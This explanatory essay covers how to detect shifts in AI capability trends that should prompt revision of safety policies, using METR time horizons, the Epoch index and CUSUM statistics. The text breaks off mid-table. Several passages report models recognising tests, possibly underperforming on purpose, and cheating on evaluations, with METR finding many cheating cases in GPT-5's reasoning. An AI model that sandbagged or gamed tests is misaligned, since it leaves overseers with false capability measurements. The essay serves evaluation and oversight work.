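# Detecting regime shifts that should trigger revision of AI safety policies

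## Why a safety rule can stop fitting the systems it governs

An AI safety rule is a requirement for developing or using AI systems that a company adopts in its safety framework or a government enacts in law. Some rules set a threshold at which stronger protections become mandatory. Others set how often a developer must test its models, or which safeguards it needs before release. The people who write a rule assume that AI systems have a certain level of ability, that they are improving at a certain pace, and that their abilities come from certain sources. While those assumptions stay roughly true, the rule operates within one capability regime. A regime shift is a lasting change that makes at least one of them false. Detecting a regime shift means working out from few and noisy measurements that such a change has happened, early enough to revise the rule but without revising it after every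 random fluctuation.

Rules of this sort are now widespread. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared twelve published company policies in 2025. Nine of them included capability thresholds, and nine included requirements for how often to test, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Regulators have used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for ability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ in US Executive Order 14110.

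Many company thresholds are if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) defines these as commitments that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. In its worked example, the "tripwire" is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has this ability may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer may store the model only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

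People who expect a dangerous ability next year and people who expect it never to arrive can both sign an if-then commitment, because its demanding requirements apply only if the ability appears. Applying the commitment still involves prediction, because developers cannot run the experiment that would settle whether a novice with the model could build a weapon. Instead, they give the model easier tests, such as biology questions, and reason that a model that fails them is unlikely to replace an expert. They also leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire.

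The commitment therefore depends on several conditions. Models have to be weak enough that easy tests can clear most of them. Progress has to be slow enough that no model gets through the buffer between one test and the next, and it has to come from something the rule tracks, such as training compute. Tests also have to keep distinguishing weaker models from stronger ones. The first condition has already become harder to meet. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

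### Crossing a threshold and outgrowing a rule

As AI systems improve, a model may cross a threshold set by a rule that still works, or the assumptions behind the rule may fail. These events call for different responses, but people often confuse them.

One example of a crossing involves the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026. The company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI's research work plausibly explains the speed-up. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already; the company had written that it "may imminently meet" it. This dispute is about the facts. Anthropic foresaw the event and described how to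 recognise it, so the proper response is to apply the rule.

A rule that AI systems have outgrown gives no such signal. A developer can run every required test on schedule, and its models can stay under every threshold, even though models now improve so much between tests that the schedule no longer gives useful warning. The proper response in this case is to review the rule.

The same event can be a threshold crossing under one policy and a regime shift under another. If AI doubles the pace of progress, the doubling crosses Anthropic's threshold. It would be a regime shift for a policy whose testing interval was set on the assumption that the old pace would continue.

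The distinction also matters because a developer whose model has just crossed a threshold has an interest in declaring the threshold out of date. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum essay, imagines the conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020: AI shows what looks like deceptive behaviour, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or has some degree of agentic ability. It argues that developers should now carry out the mitigations they would have promised then. This demand is fair where the old condition was a good sign of danger, but much weaker for "some degree of agentic capabilities", a phrase that now covers ordinary coding assistants. Pausing on that ground alone would mean enforcing a rule that no longer fits. In either case, a developer who wants to revise a rule needs evidence that an assumption behind it has failed, not just that the rule is inconvenient.

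### Four kinds of regime shift

A level shift is a one-time jump in ability, after which progress continues at its old pace. Anthropic's Claude Mythos may have brought one. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a pair of forum comments, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph of scores on Anthropic's internal index of model ability. dprkay reads the scores as showing both a substantial jump with Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and accepts METR's argument that a jump alone does not explain them. This is one person's fit to a small number of points. A jump matters to a safety rule because a single release can take a model through the whole buffer. Afterwards, the old testing interval may be adequate again, but safeguards that suited the weaker models are not.

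A slope change is a lasting change in how fast ability rises. METR's best-known series tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 data, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. The essay also describes progress as becoming roughly twice as fast in early 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.

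Forecasts based on an old trend can go wrong within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the "somewhat less than 20 hours" that the long-run trend implied. By 5 March, METR's estimate for the newly released Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and the forecast looked much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

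The faster slope may not last. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that it will ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) takes up a sizeable fraction of computing budgets and can no longer grow as quickly as it has. But two years at the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have produced. Returning to the old pace would not undo that gain, so a temporary change in slope produces a lasting shift in level.

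A safety rule can stop fitting AI systems when models improve in a way the rule does not track. Bengio and colleagues describe inference-time scaling, in which a model uses more computing power when answering, to work through intermediate steps. This brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. A rule that counts only the computing power used in training does not count this extra use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the resources used in pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, as an example of a proxy that can go wrong. Changing the threshold does not fix such a rule, because the rule still measures the wrong thing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises policymakers to prepare to replace a metric as well as update its value.

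The evidence a safety rule relies on can change while AI itself stays on trend, because a measurement can stop being usable. Since 8 May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had already come with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly everything in the test. A rule that required new safeguards at a horizon of, say, 40 hours would be unworkable on those data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models have also become more likely to tell a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues say this is one reason dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

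Changes in measurement can also look like a level shift. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the revisions mainly to the new tasks and to random noise.

### A worked example: testing every six months

Suppose a company decides to test its models for dangerous abilities every six months, when time horizons are doubling every 7 months. Horizons grow between tests by a factor of 2^(*I*/*D*), where *I* is the interval between tests and *D* is the doubling time. Here that factor is 2^(6/7), or about 1.8. With a doubling time of 105 days, the essay's 3.5 months, it is about 3.3.

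Suppose also that the company's tests trigger a warning at half the horizon it considers dangerous. If a model falls just below the warning line, its successor needs slightly more than twice its horizon to cross the danger line. At the old pace, horizons grow only 1.8-fold between tests, so this cannot happen before the next test. At the new pace it can, so a dangerous model can arrive between tests without warning even though the company has kept its promise.

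How far the interval falls short depends on the doubling time, which differs by period in METR's January 2026 revision. The last column shows the testing interval that would restore the original 1.8-fold growth.

| Basis | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Interval for 1.8-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models from 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 1.9-fold | 168 days |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6-fold | 112 days |
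| *METR Time Horizons*, recent models | 105 days | 3.3-fold | 90 days |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1-fold | 76 days |

For models since 2023, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, or growth of 2.2-fold to 3.3-fold in six months. Even the slowest growth in that range exceeds the twofold margin. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. The chart therefore can't be used to check the pace since then.

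The doubling time is also more robust than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A danger line set at a fixed number of hours depends on the horizons, so it is less reliable than a testing interval based on the doubling time.

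Equal percentage increases in an AI's time horizon need not reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so a tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's estimates of time horizons rise from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (2024) to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). Part of the steep rise since 2024 therefore falls in the range where horizons are easier to lengthen, and the shorter doubling times probably overstate how much faster ability has grown.

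Google DeepMind's framework allows for this problem in principle. The company says it may test more often, or adjust the level at which its tests raise an alert, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the framework 10% on testing frequency, partly because the company does not explain what the buffer is. The reviewers also object to any schedule that depends on noticing a jump in capabilities, and prefer frequent tests at a steady rate, because a jump may be too large to prepare for by the time it is noticed. Steady testing limits how long a jump can go unnoticed, but someone still has to choose how often to test, and that choice depends on an assumed pace of progress, as the six-month interval did.

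### Noticing the change

A household water meter can illustrate the terms statisticians use for this kind of problem. Suppose a family reads its meter every week. Its usual consumption, including ordinary ups and downs, is the baseline. One night a pipe under the garden cracks unnoticed, and that night is the change point. If the family calls a plumber after every high reading, some calls will be false alarms because house guests, not a leak, raised the reading. If it waits for several high readings in a row, it will rarely call a plumber unnecessarily, but the leak will run for longer. The time from the crack to the call is the detection delay. With AI, the readings are test results for new models. They arrive irregularly, at most a few times a month, and testers sometimes replace the tests, as if the family had switched meters.

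An outdated rule can be too weak, as the six-month interval became, or it can burden systems it no longer suits. For example, as computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the best. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

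False alarms waste reviews, and Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that they also erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed changes let harm build up unseen. The harm from a missed change also depends on the pace of progress. If models' horizons double every 105 days, a review that begins six months late has to deal with models whose horizons are more than three times as long as those that should have prompted it.

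## What capability measurements register and what they miss

Every detector, whatever its statistical method, works on a list of models, each with a date and a score. The date is usually the day of release. The score comes from tests, and a single test stays useful only briefly because it can't rank models that fail or pass nearly all of it. To follow progress over several years, researchers have to put many tests on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon do this in different ways.

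### How benchmark scores become an index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They give each model *m* an ability *C*ₘ and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_b, and assume that

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (*C*ₘ − *D*_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. When the benchmark's discrimination, α_b, is high, scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of ability.

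Two benchmarks can go on the same scale if some models have scores on both. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. Model A scores 73% on it, which puts A's ability at 1, and model B scores 88%, which puts B's at 2. On a harder benchmark, A scores 12% and B scores 50%. B's 50% means the harder benchmark's difficulty equals B's ability, 2. A is one unit weaker, and 12% lies at −2 on the logistic curve, so the discrimination must be 2. A newer model that scores 88% on the harder benchmark then has an ability of 3, even if it has no score on the easy one.

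Real scores never fit this exactly, so Ho and colleagues choose all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together to minimize the squared errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. After dropping models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, they had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The scores do not determine the scale's zero or unit. Predictions stay the same if you add 5 to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every discrimination. The researchers therefore fix one older benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Epoch's public index uses the same method with a different zero and unit, and GPT-5 scores about 150 on it.

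Because the index estimates model abilities and benchmark difficulties jointly, new results can change the scores of old models. Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, since few models have yet done well on them. Those estimates, and the ability scores that depend on them, will change as stronger models take the benchmarks. Testing whether a detector would have raised an alarm last June therefore requires the version of the index available at that time.

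### How METR fits a time horizon

METR uses a similar curve but takes difficulty from a stopwatch. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, began by timing people with relevant expertise. The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Typically about four professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure, as Nguyen and Fithian note. A model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. For each model, METR fits

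P(success) = σ(β (log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Tasks that closely resemble one another get less weight each. To find a confidence interval, METR redraws the task families, tasks and attempts at random many times and fits the curve again.

The curve for a strong model is quite flat. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a horizon of 12 hours and a β of roughly 0.6. A model with these values succeeds on 80% of tasks that take about 1.2 hours, 50% of 12-hour tasks, and about 40% of 24-hour tasks. If its success rate on 12-hour tasks rose from 50% to 55%, with β unchanged, its horizon would rise to nearly 17 hours.

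Results on very easy tasks matter as well. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real curve had to stay shallow to allow for a few odd failures on easy tasks, and a shallow curve crosses 50% later. Other defensible choices also lower the estimate:

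| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that are not public | Opus 4.6 falls 40%, to 7.2 hours |
| Use another reasonable curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correct for noise in the human times | The best models fall by perhaps 30% (plausibly 0–60%) |

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these, often worth a factor of 2 in either direction.

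These errors fall mainly on the newest models, which makes a recent change harder to detect. If the latest horizon should be 35% lower, the error is 0.62 doublings. At one doubling every 105 days, models gain about seven doublings in two years, so the error is 9% of the gain. Over six months they gain only 1.7 doublings, so the same error is 36% of the gain. The data can therefore be strong evidence of a long-run trend but weak evidence that the trend has just changed.

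METR has already made one error of this kind. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting procedure included an unintended penalty that made the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. An error that grows with ability makes the trend steeper, so a detector would have counted part of this error as faster progress.

In a January note on the limitations of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) reports a concern raised by Tom Cunningham, a researcher there. Most of the longer tasks lack human timings, so a systematic mistake in estimating them would distort the estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that the doubling time itself could be wrong if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. The published data are not sufficient to test this.

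### When the tests run out

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the top of that interval exceeds the length of any task the model attempted. In January, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31, but by May that was no longer enough.

The upper end of the interval is about 6.5 times the lower end, a difference of 2.7 doublings. At 105 days per doubling, that is about nine months of progress. This one measurement is therefore too imprecise to show whether a company had doubled its pace for several months before Mythos or had not changed pace at all. Saturation mostly lengthens the delay in detecting a change, because scores can no longer rise enough to show how much models are still improving.

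Combining many benchmarks, as the ECI does, postpones the problem. Because of the logistic curve, small errors in scores near the ceiling produce large errors in estimated ability. On a benchmark with discrimination 1, going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 units of ability, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Some benchmarks also contain faulty questions, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. When successive models all score at that limit, progress appears to have stalled.

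Harder tests restore the signal, but a new suite can change a model's score by itself, as METR's January revision did for GPT-5. A further METR update in November, by Kinniment and colleagues, included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The remedy is to run old and new tests side by side on several models before retiring the old ones. Otherwise, analysts cannot separate the effect of the new test from a real jump in capability.

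### Skills outside the tests, and models outside the data

Software and mathematics are easy to test because a program can check the answers. METR points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so a benchmark of automatically graded tasks will tend to overstate performance on other work.

The gap varies widely. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The November update included open-ended work related to AI research. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

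A constant gap between horizons on the benchmark and in messy work does little harm to change detection. If the horizons in messy work are always a thirtieth of those on the benchmark, both double at the same time. If the gap changes, benchmark trends can mislead. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated benchmark trend. If that holds, an alarm from benchmark data could be right for a safety rule about coding ability and false for one about open-ended research. Both series could also miss a real change. Neither was built to track practical help with biological weapons, for example, so a change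 confined to that skill might not affect them.

The ECI averages over differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on the image benchmark. The mix of benchmarks therefore affects which company appears to be speeding up. If many new coding benchmarks are added at once, they favour a company that concentrates on code.

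Outsiders also see the best models late. Companies use models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. After a release, METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and it does not promise to measure every one; its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a figure. If companies always released models three months after finishing them, the public trend would have the right slope but run three months behind. With time horizons doubling every 105 days, the best finished model would then have a time horizon 1.8 times as long as the best public one. If the lag grows, the public trend flattens even if progress has not slowed. If a company then releases several held-back models together, the public trend jumps.

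Outsiders who see only public models may misjudge what kind of regime shift is under way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone were consistent with a one-off jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Giving an outside reviewer access only partly solves the problem, because the public may still be unable to check the reviewer's reasoning. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

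Lastly, a score may not reflect what a model can do. A model that recognises a test may behave differently or do worse than it could. It may also cheat by passing without doing the task. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and found many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist about whether the measured results could be misleading.

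For detecting regime shifts, changes in how much models hide their abilities or cheat on tests matter more than the amount. If every generation hides the same share of its ability, the scores still show the trend. If each generation hides more than the last, the scores can miss an acceleration, while increasingly successful cheating makes them show one that did not happen. Reviewing a sample of every model's attempts and publishing how many results changed would at least let others see in which direction the error is changing.

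### Whether "twice as fast" depends on the scale

A safety rule may depend on whether AI is improving at twice its former pace. Even if scores contained no error, that comparison would make sense only if units were equal along the whole scale. Kilometres are, but it is much less clear that a one-unit gain on the ECI represents the same increase in ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

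A transformation that keeps the models in the same order but stretches some parts of the scale more than others can change whether progress appears to speed up or slow down. Suppose the best model's score at yearly intervals is 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6, so the pace of progress doubles after the second year. If an analyst squares the scores, they become 0, 1, 4, 16 and 36, and the average pace in the last two years is eight times that of the first two. If the analyst takes square roots instead, progress slows by about a quarter. Changing the scale's arbitrary zero and unit does not cause this problem. Multiplying every score by 60 and adding a constant multiplies the slopes before and after a change point by 60, so their ratio stays the same.

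The logistic curve determines how the ECI converts benchmark scores into ability. On a benchmark of discrimination 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. No experiment established that the second gain is twice the first. Ho and colleagues chose the curve because it was the simplest one with roughly the right shape.

The choice of curve is probably a smaller worry than the change in benchmarks over time. Any plausible S-shaped curve must still fit the same scores, which rules out distortions as large as squaring the index, and the alternatives mostly change the gaps between neighbouring models. Test designers write benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, and those released since 2024 lean heavily towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies began training models for such work. Their fitted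 discriminations average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. The statistical model corrects for this difference only if the logistic curve has the right shape for every benchmark. Otherwise, steady progress can appear to speed up or slow down when new benchmarks replace old ones.

Time horizons come closer to having a natural unit, since an hour of human work means something outside AI testing. But each doubling of human time does not make a task harder for AI by the same amount, as Nguyen and Fithian showed for the shorter tasks. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve common to all models, and the curve predicted held-out results better. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The fit does not use release dates, so this growth is a finding rather than an assumption.

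Defenders of these measures can also cite their close agreement. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models METR had measured. The line explained 85% of the variation among the remaining models (*R*² = 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Each additional unit of ability corresponded to a time horizon about 40 times longer.

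The correlation between METR's measure and the ECI is good evidence that both put models in a sensible order, but weaker evidence of a change of pace. Any two series that rise for years will correlate strongly, whether or not their growth rates change at the same time. Even if both speed up together, the cause could lie in the tests. METR's suite combines very short software actions with longer projects. If the longer projects separate models more sharply, METR's trend would steepen as models reached them, much as the ECI would when newer benchmarks replaced older ones. Both series steepen in 2024, but because the tests could explain both changes, their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than two independent observations would be.

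Revenue does not depend on the benchmarks that either of them uses. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026 data. But Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, and that Anthropic's share of the total was rising. That rising share alone makes combined growth appear to accelerate. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 that grows 3.5-fold a year and another has revenue of 1 that grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays constant.

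How much the objection matters depends on the safety rule. If a rule sets the testing interval by the growth of time horizons, the logarithm of the horizon is the right scale by construction, whether or not it measures ability in general. A rule that refers to "twice the rate of progress" without naming a scale is more open to the objection. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that estimates of the speed-up in METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the analysts treated the benchmarks. Whoever writes such a rule can remove much of the ambiguity by fixing the index, benchmarks and method of analysis in advance, and by checking whether the result still holds when the scale is stretched by a reasonable amount.

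### Leading and lagging indicators

Benchmark trends are lagging indicators, because a faster trend appears only after a company has finished the faster research, trained the models and run the tests. If AI is making researchers more productive, the staff may notice well before a better model exists. Staff surveys, measures of internal output and research spending can therefore serve as leading indicators, and they fail in different ways from benchmarks.

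Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how much can go wrong with a survey. The company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

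METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that Anthropic's employee survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as those who put it at 45%. METR rated this a significant issue. It gave the same rating to the weight Anthropic placed on the survey, because METR's own controlled trials had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work.

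METR considered the small sample a minor issue, though even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. Five participants initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. However, one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

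The follow-up rechecked only the answers that pointed to danger. Even if every conversation was fair, this could remove false alarms but could not find an employee who had ticked "unlikely" by mistake. The survey's wording also favored answers that indicated less danger. Its introduction described the survey as a main input on "ruling out" the higher risk level, and a heading asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an option below 1% or a free choice of percentage.

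METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use was lagging, and was available only because the review came after the release. METR also criticised the question itself, because AI could speed up progress dramatically while people still chose the direction of research. Ruling out full automation would therefore not rule out such a speed-up.

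Records of output avoid the trouble with opinions, but they measure activity. Anthropic's programmers can produce much more code without the company's research speeding up as much. Thomas Kwa analyzes how far a rise in code output translates into faster research, though some of his colleagues at METR dispute his analysis. A comment on the analysis gives a simple limiting case. If half of all research time went to work other than coding, and each project still needs as much of that work as before, even instant coding could only double the number of finished projects. If code output more than doubles, some of the extra code must be adding little, or the projects must have changed.

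METR suggested tracking spending on the various inputs to AI research and algorithmic efficiency (how much computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability). Companies have these figures between model releases, so a detector that used them could be updated more often. However, spending can rise without results, so a sudden increase in spending is better treated as a reason to run extra tests than as proof of a regime shift.

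Incidents can reveal behaviour that no test had covered. METR has published a brief investigation of how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Trends in incidents are hard to interpret because incidents are rare, companies do not report them uniformly, and their number grows as more people use AI, even if the systems stay the same. A rise in the count is informative only after adjusting for the amount of use. A single serious incident can still justify a review if it directly shows that an assumption behind a safety rule is false.

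## Detecting a change as evidence arrives

An analyst who runs an ordinary significance test after every new benchmark score, survey or spending figure, and raises an alarm at the first positive result, will raise too many false alarms. Medical statisticians worked out the reason decades ago. Each test is another chance to conclude wrongly that the old baseline no longer holds, so the overall chance of a false alarm rises above the error rate set for a single test.

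A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive if nothing has changed, but only if the analyst runs it once. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes the two-page note in which McPherson explained this to doctors. He showed that testing a clinical trial's accumulating data ten times raises the false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Using a 1.07% level for each of the ten tests brings the overall rate back to 5%.

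That correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance, and nobody knows how many months a safety rule will stay in force. If testing never stops, a false alarm is eventually certain. Suppose an analyst tests the average of the first 10 results and later the average of the first 1,000. In the later test, 99% of the data are new, so its outcome is almost independent of the earlier one. Each hundredfold increase in the data therefore brings another, nearly independent 5% chance of a false alarm, and an endless series of such chances must produce one. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls the analyst "predestined" to make this mistake. The false alarm rate also rises quickly. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and tested them after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests gave far more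 than 5% false positives, while tests built for continuous monitoring stayed below 5%.

An ordinary test on all the data is also slow. Suppose monthly results stay at the baseline for 60 months and then rise by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual scatter. The average of the whole record barely moves at first, so the test would typically need about 18 months of data after the change to reach significance. An analyst who knew the date of the change and used only later results would need about four. A good detector therefore has to search over possible change points while limiting the false alarms that the search creates.

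### Adding up the evidence

The first step is to score a single result. Let *f*₀ be the probability distribution of results before the change and *f*₁ the distribution afterwards. The log-likelihood ratio of a result *x* is

ℓ(*x*) = log [*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*)],

with natural logarithms here and below. It is positive if *x* is more likely under *f*₁ and negative if *x* is more likely under *f*₀. If the results are independent, the scores for several months add up to the score for all of them together.

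For example, let *x* be the distance of a month's result above the baseline, in standard deviations. Suppose *x* follows a normal curve centred on 0 before the change and the same curve centred on 1 afterwards. The score is ℓ(*x*) = *x* − 0.5, which averages −0.5 a month before the change and +0.5 a month after it.

A plain running total of these scores would sink during a long quiet period and then need years to climb back. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed never letting the total fall below zero. This is the CUSUM procedure:

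*W*(*t*) = max(0, *W*(*t* − 1) + ℓ(*x*ₜ)), starting from *W*(0) = 0, with an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *b*.

Here it is at work on eight made-up monthly results, with *b* = 3. The change comes between months 4 and 5.

| Month | Result *x* | Score *x* − 0.5 | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
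| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.2 (alarm) |

The result for month 2 was high by chance, and the result for month 3 offset it. Evidence of a change built up from month 5, and the alarm came with the fourth result after the change. No single month's result would have been significant in an ordinary 5% test, which requires a result at least about 1.96 standard deviations from the baseline.

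Resetting the sum to zero is how CUSUM searches for the change point. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, *W* equals the largest total you can get by starting the sum in any month so far, or zero if every such total is negative. In month 8 the best starting point is month 5. The last month at zero therefore gives a rough estimate of the change point, which helps whoever has to find out what happened. Polunchenko (2016) writes in *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* that Page also noticed that CUSUM amounts to running the same test repeatedly. Each test adds up evidence until the total either reaches *b*, which sounds the alarm, or falls to zero, which starts the test again.

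Page proposed CUSUM as a more efficient alternative to the Shewhart chart, a simpler tool that is still common in industrial quality control. A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when the latest result falls outside fixed limits, whereas CUSUM also uses the earlier results. JMP, a maker of statistical software, compares the two using a CUSUM that subtracts 0.5 from each result, as above, but has a threshold of 5. Both charts can raise alarms in either direction.

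| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Average number of results to an alarm, Shewhart | Average number of results to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
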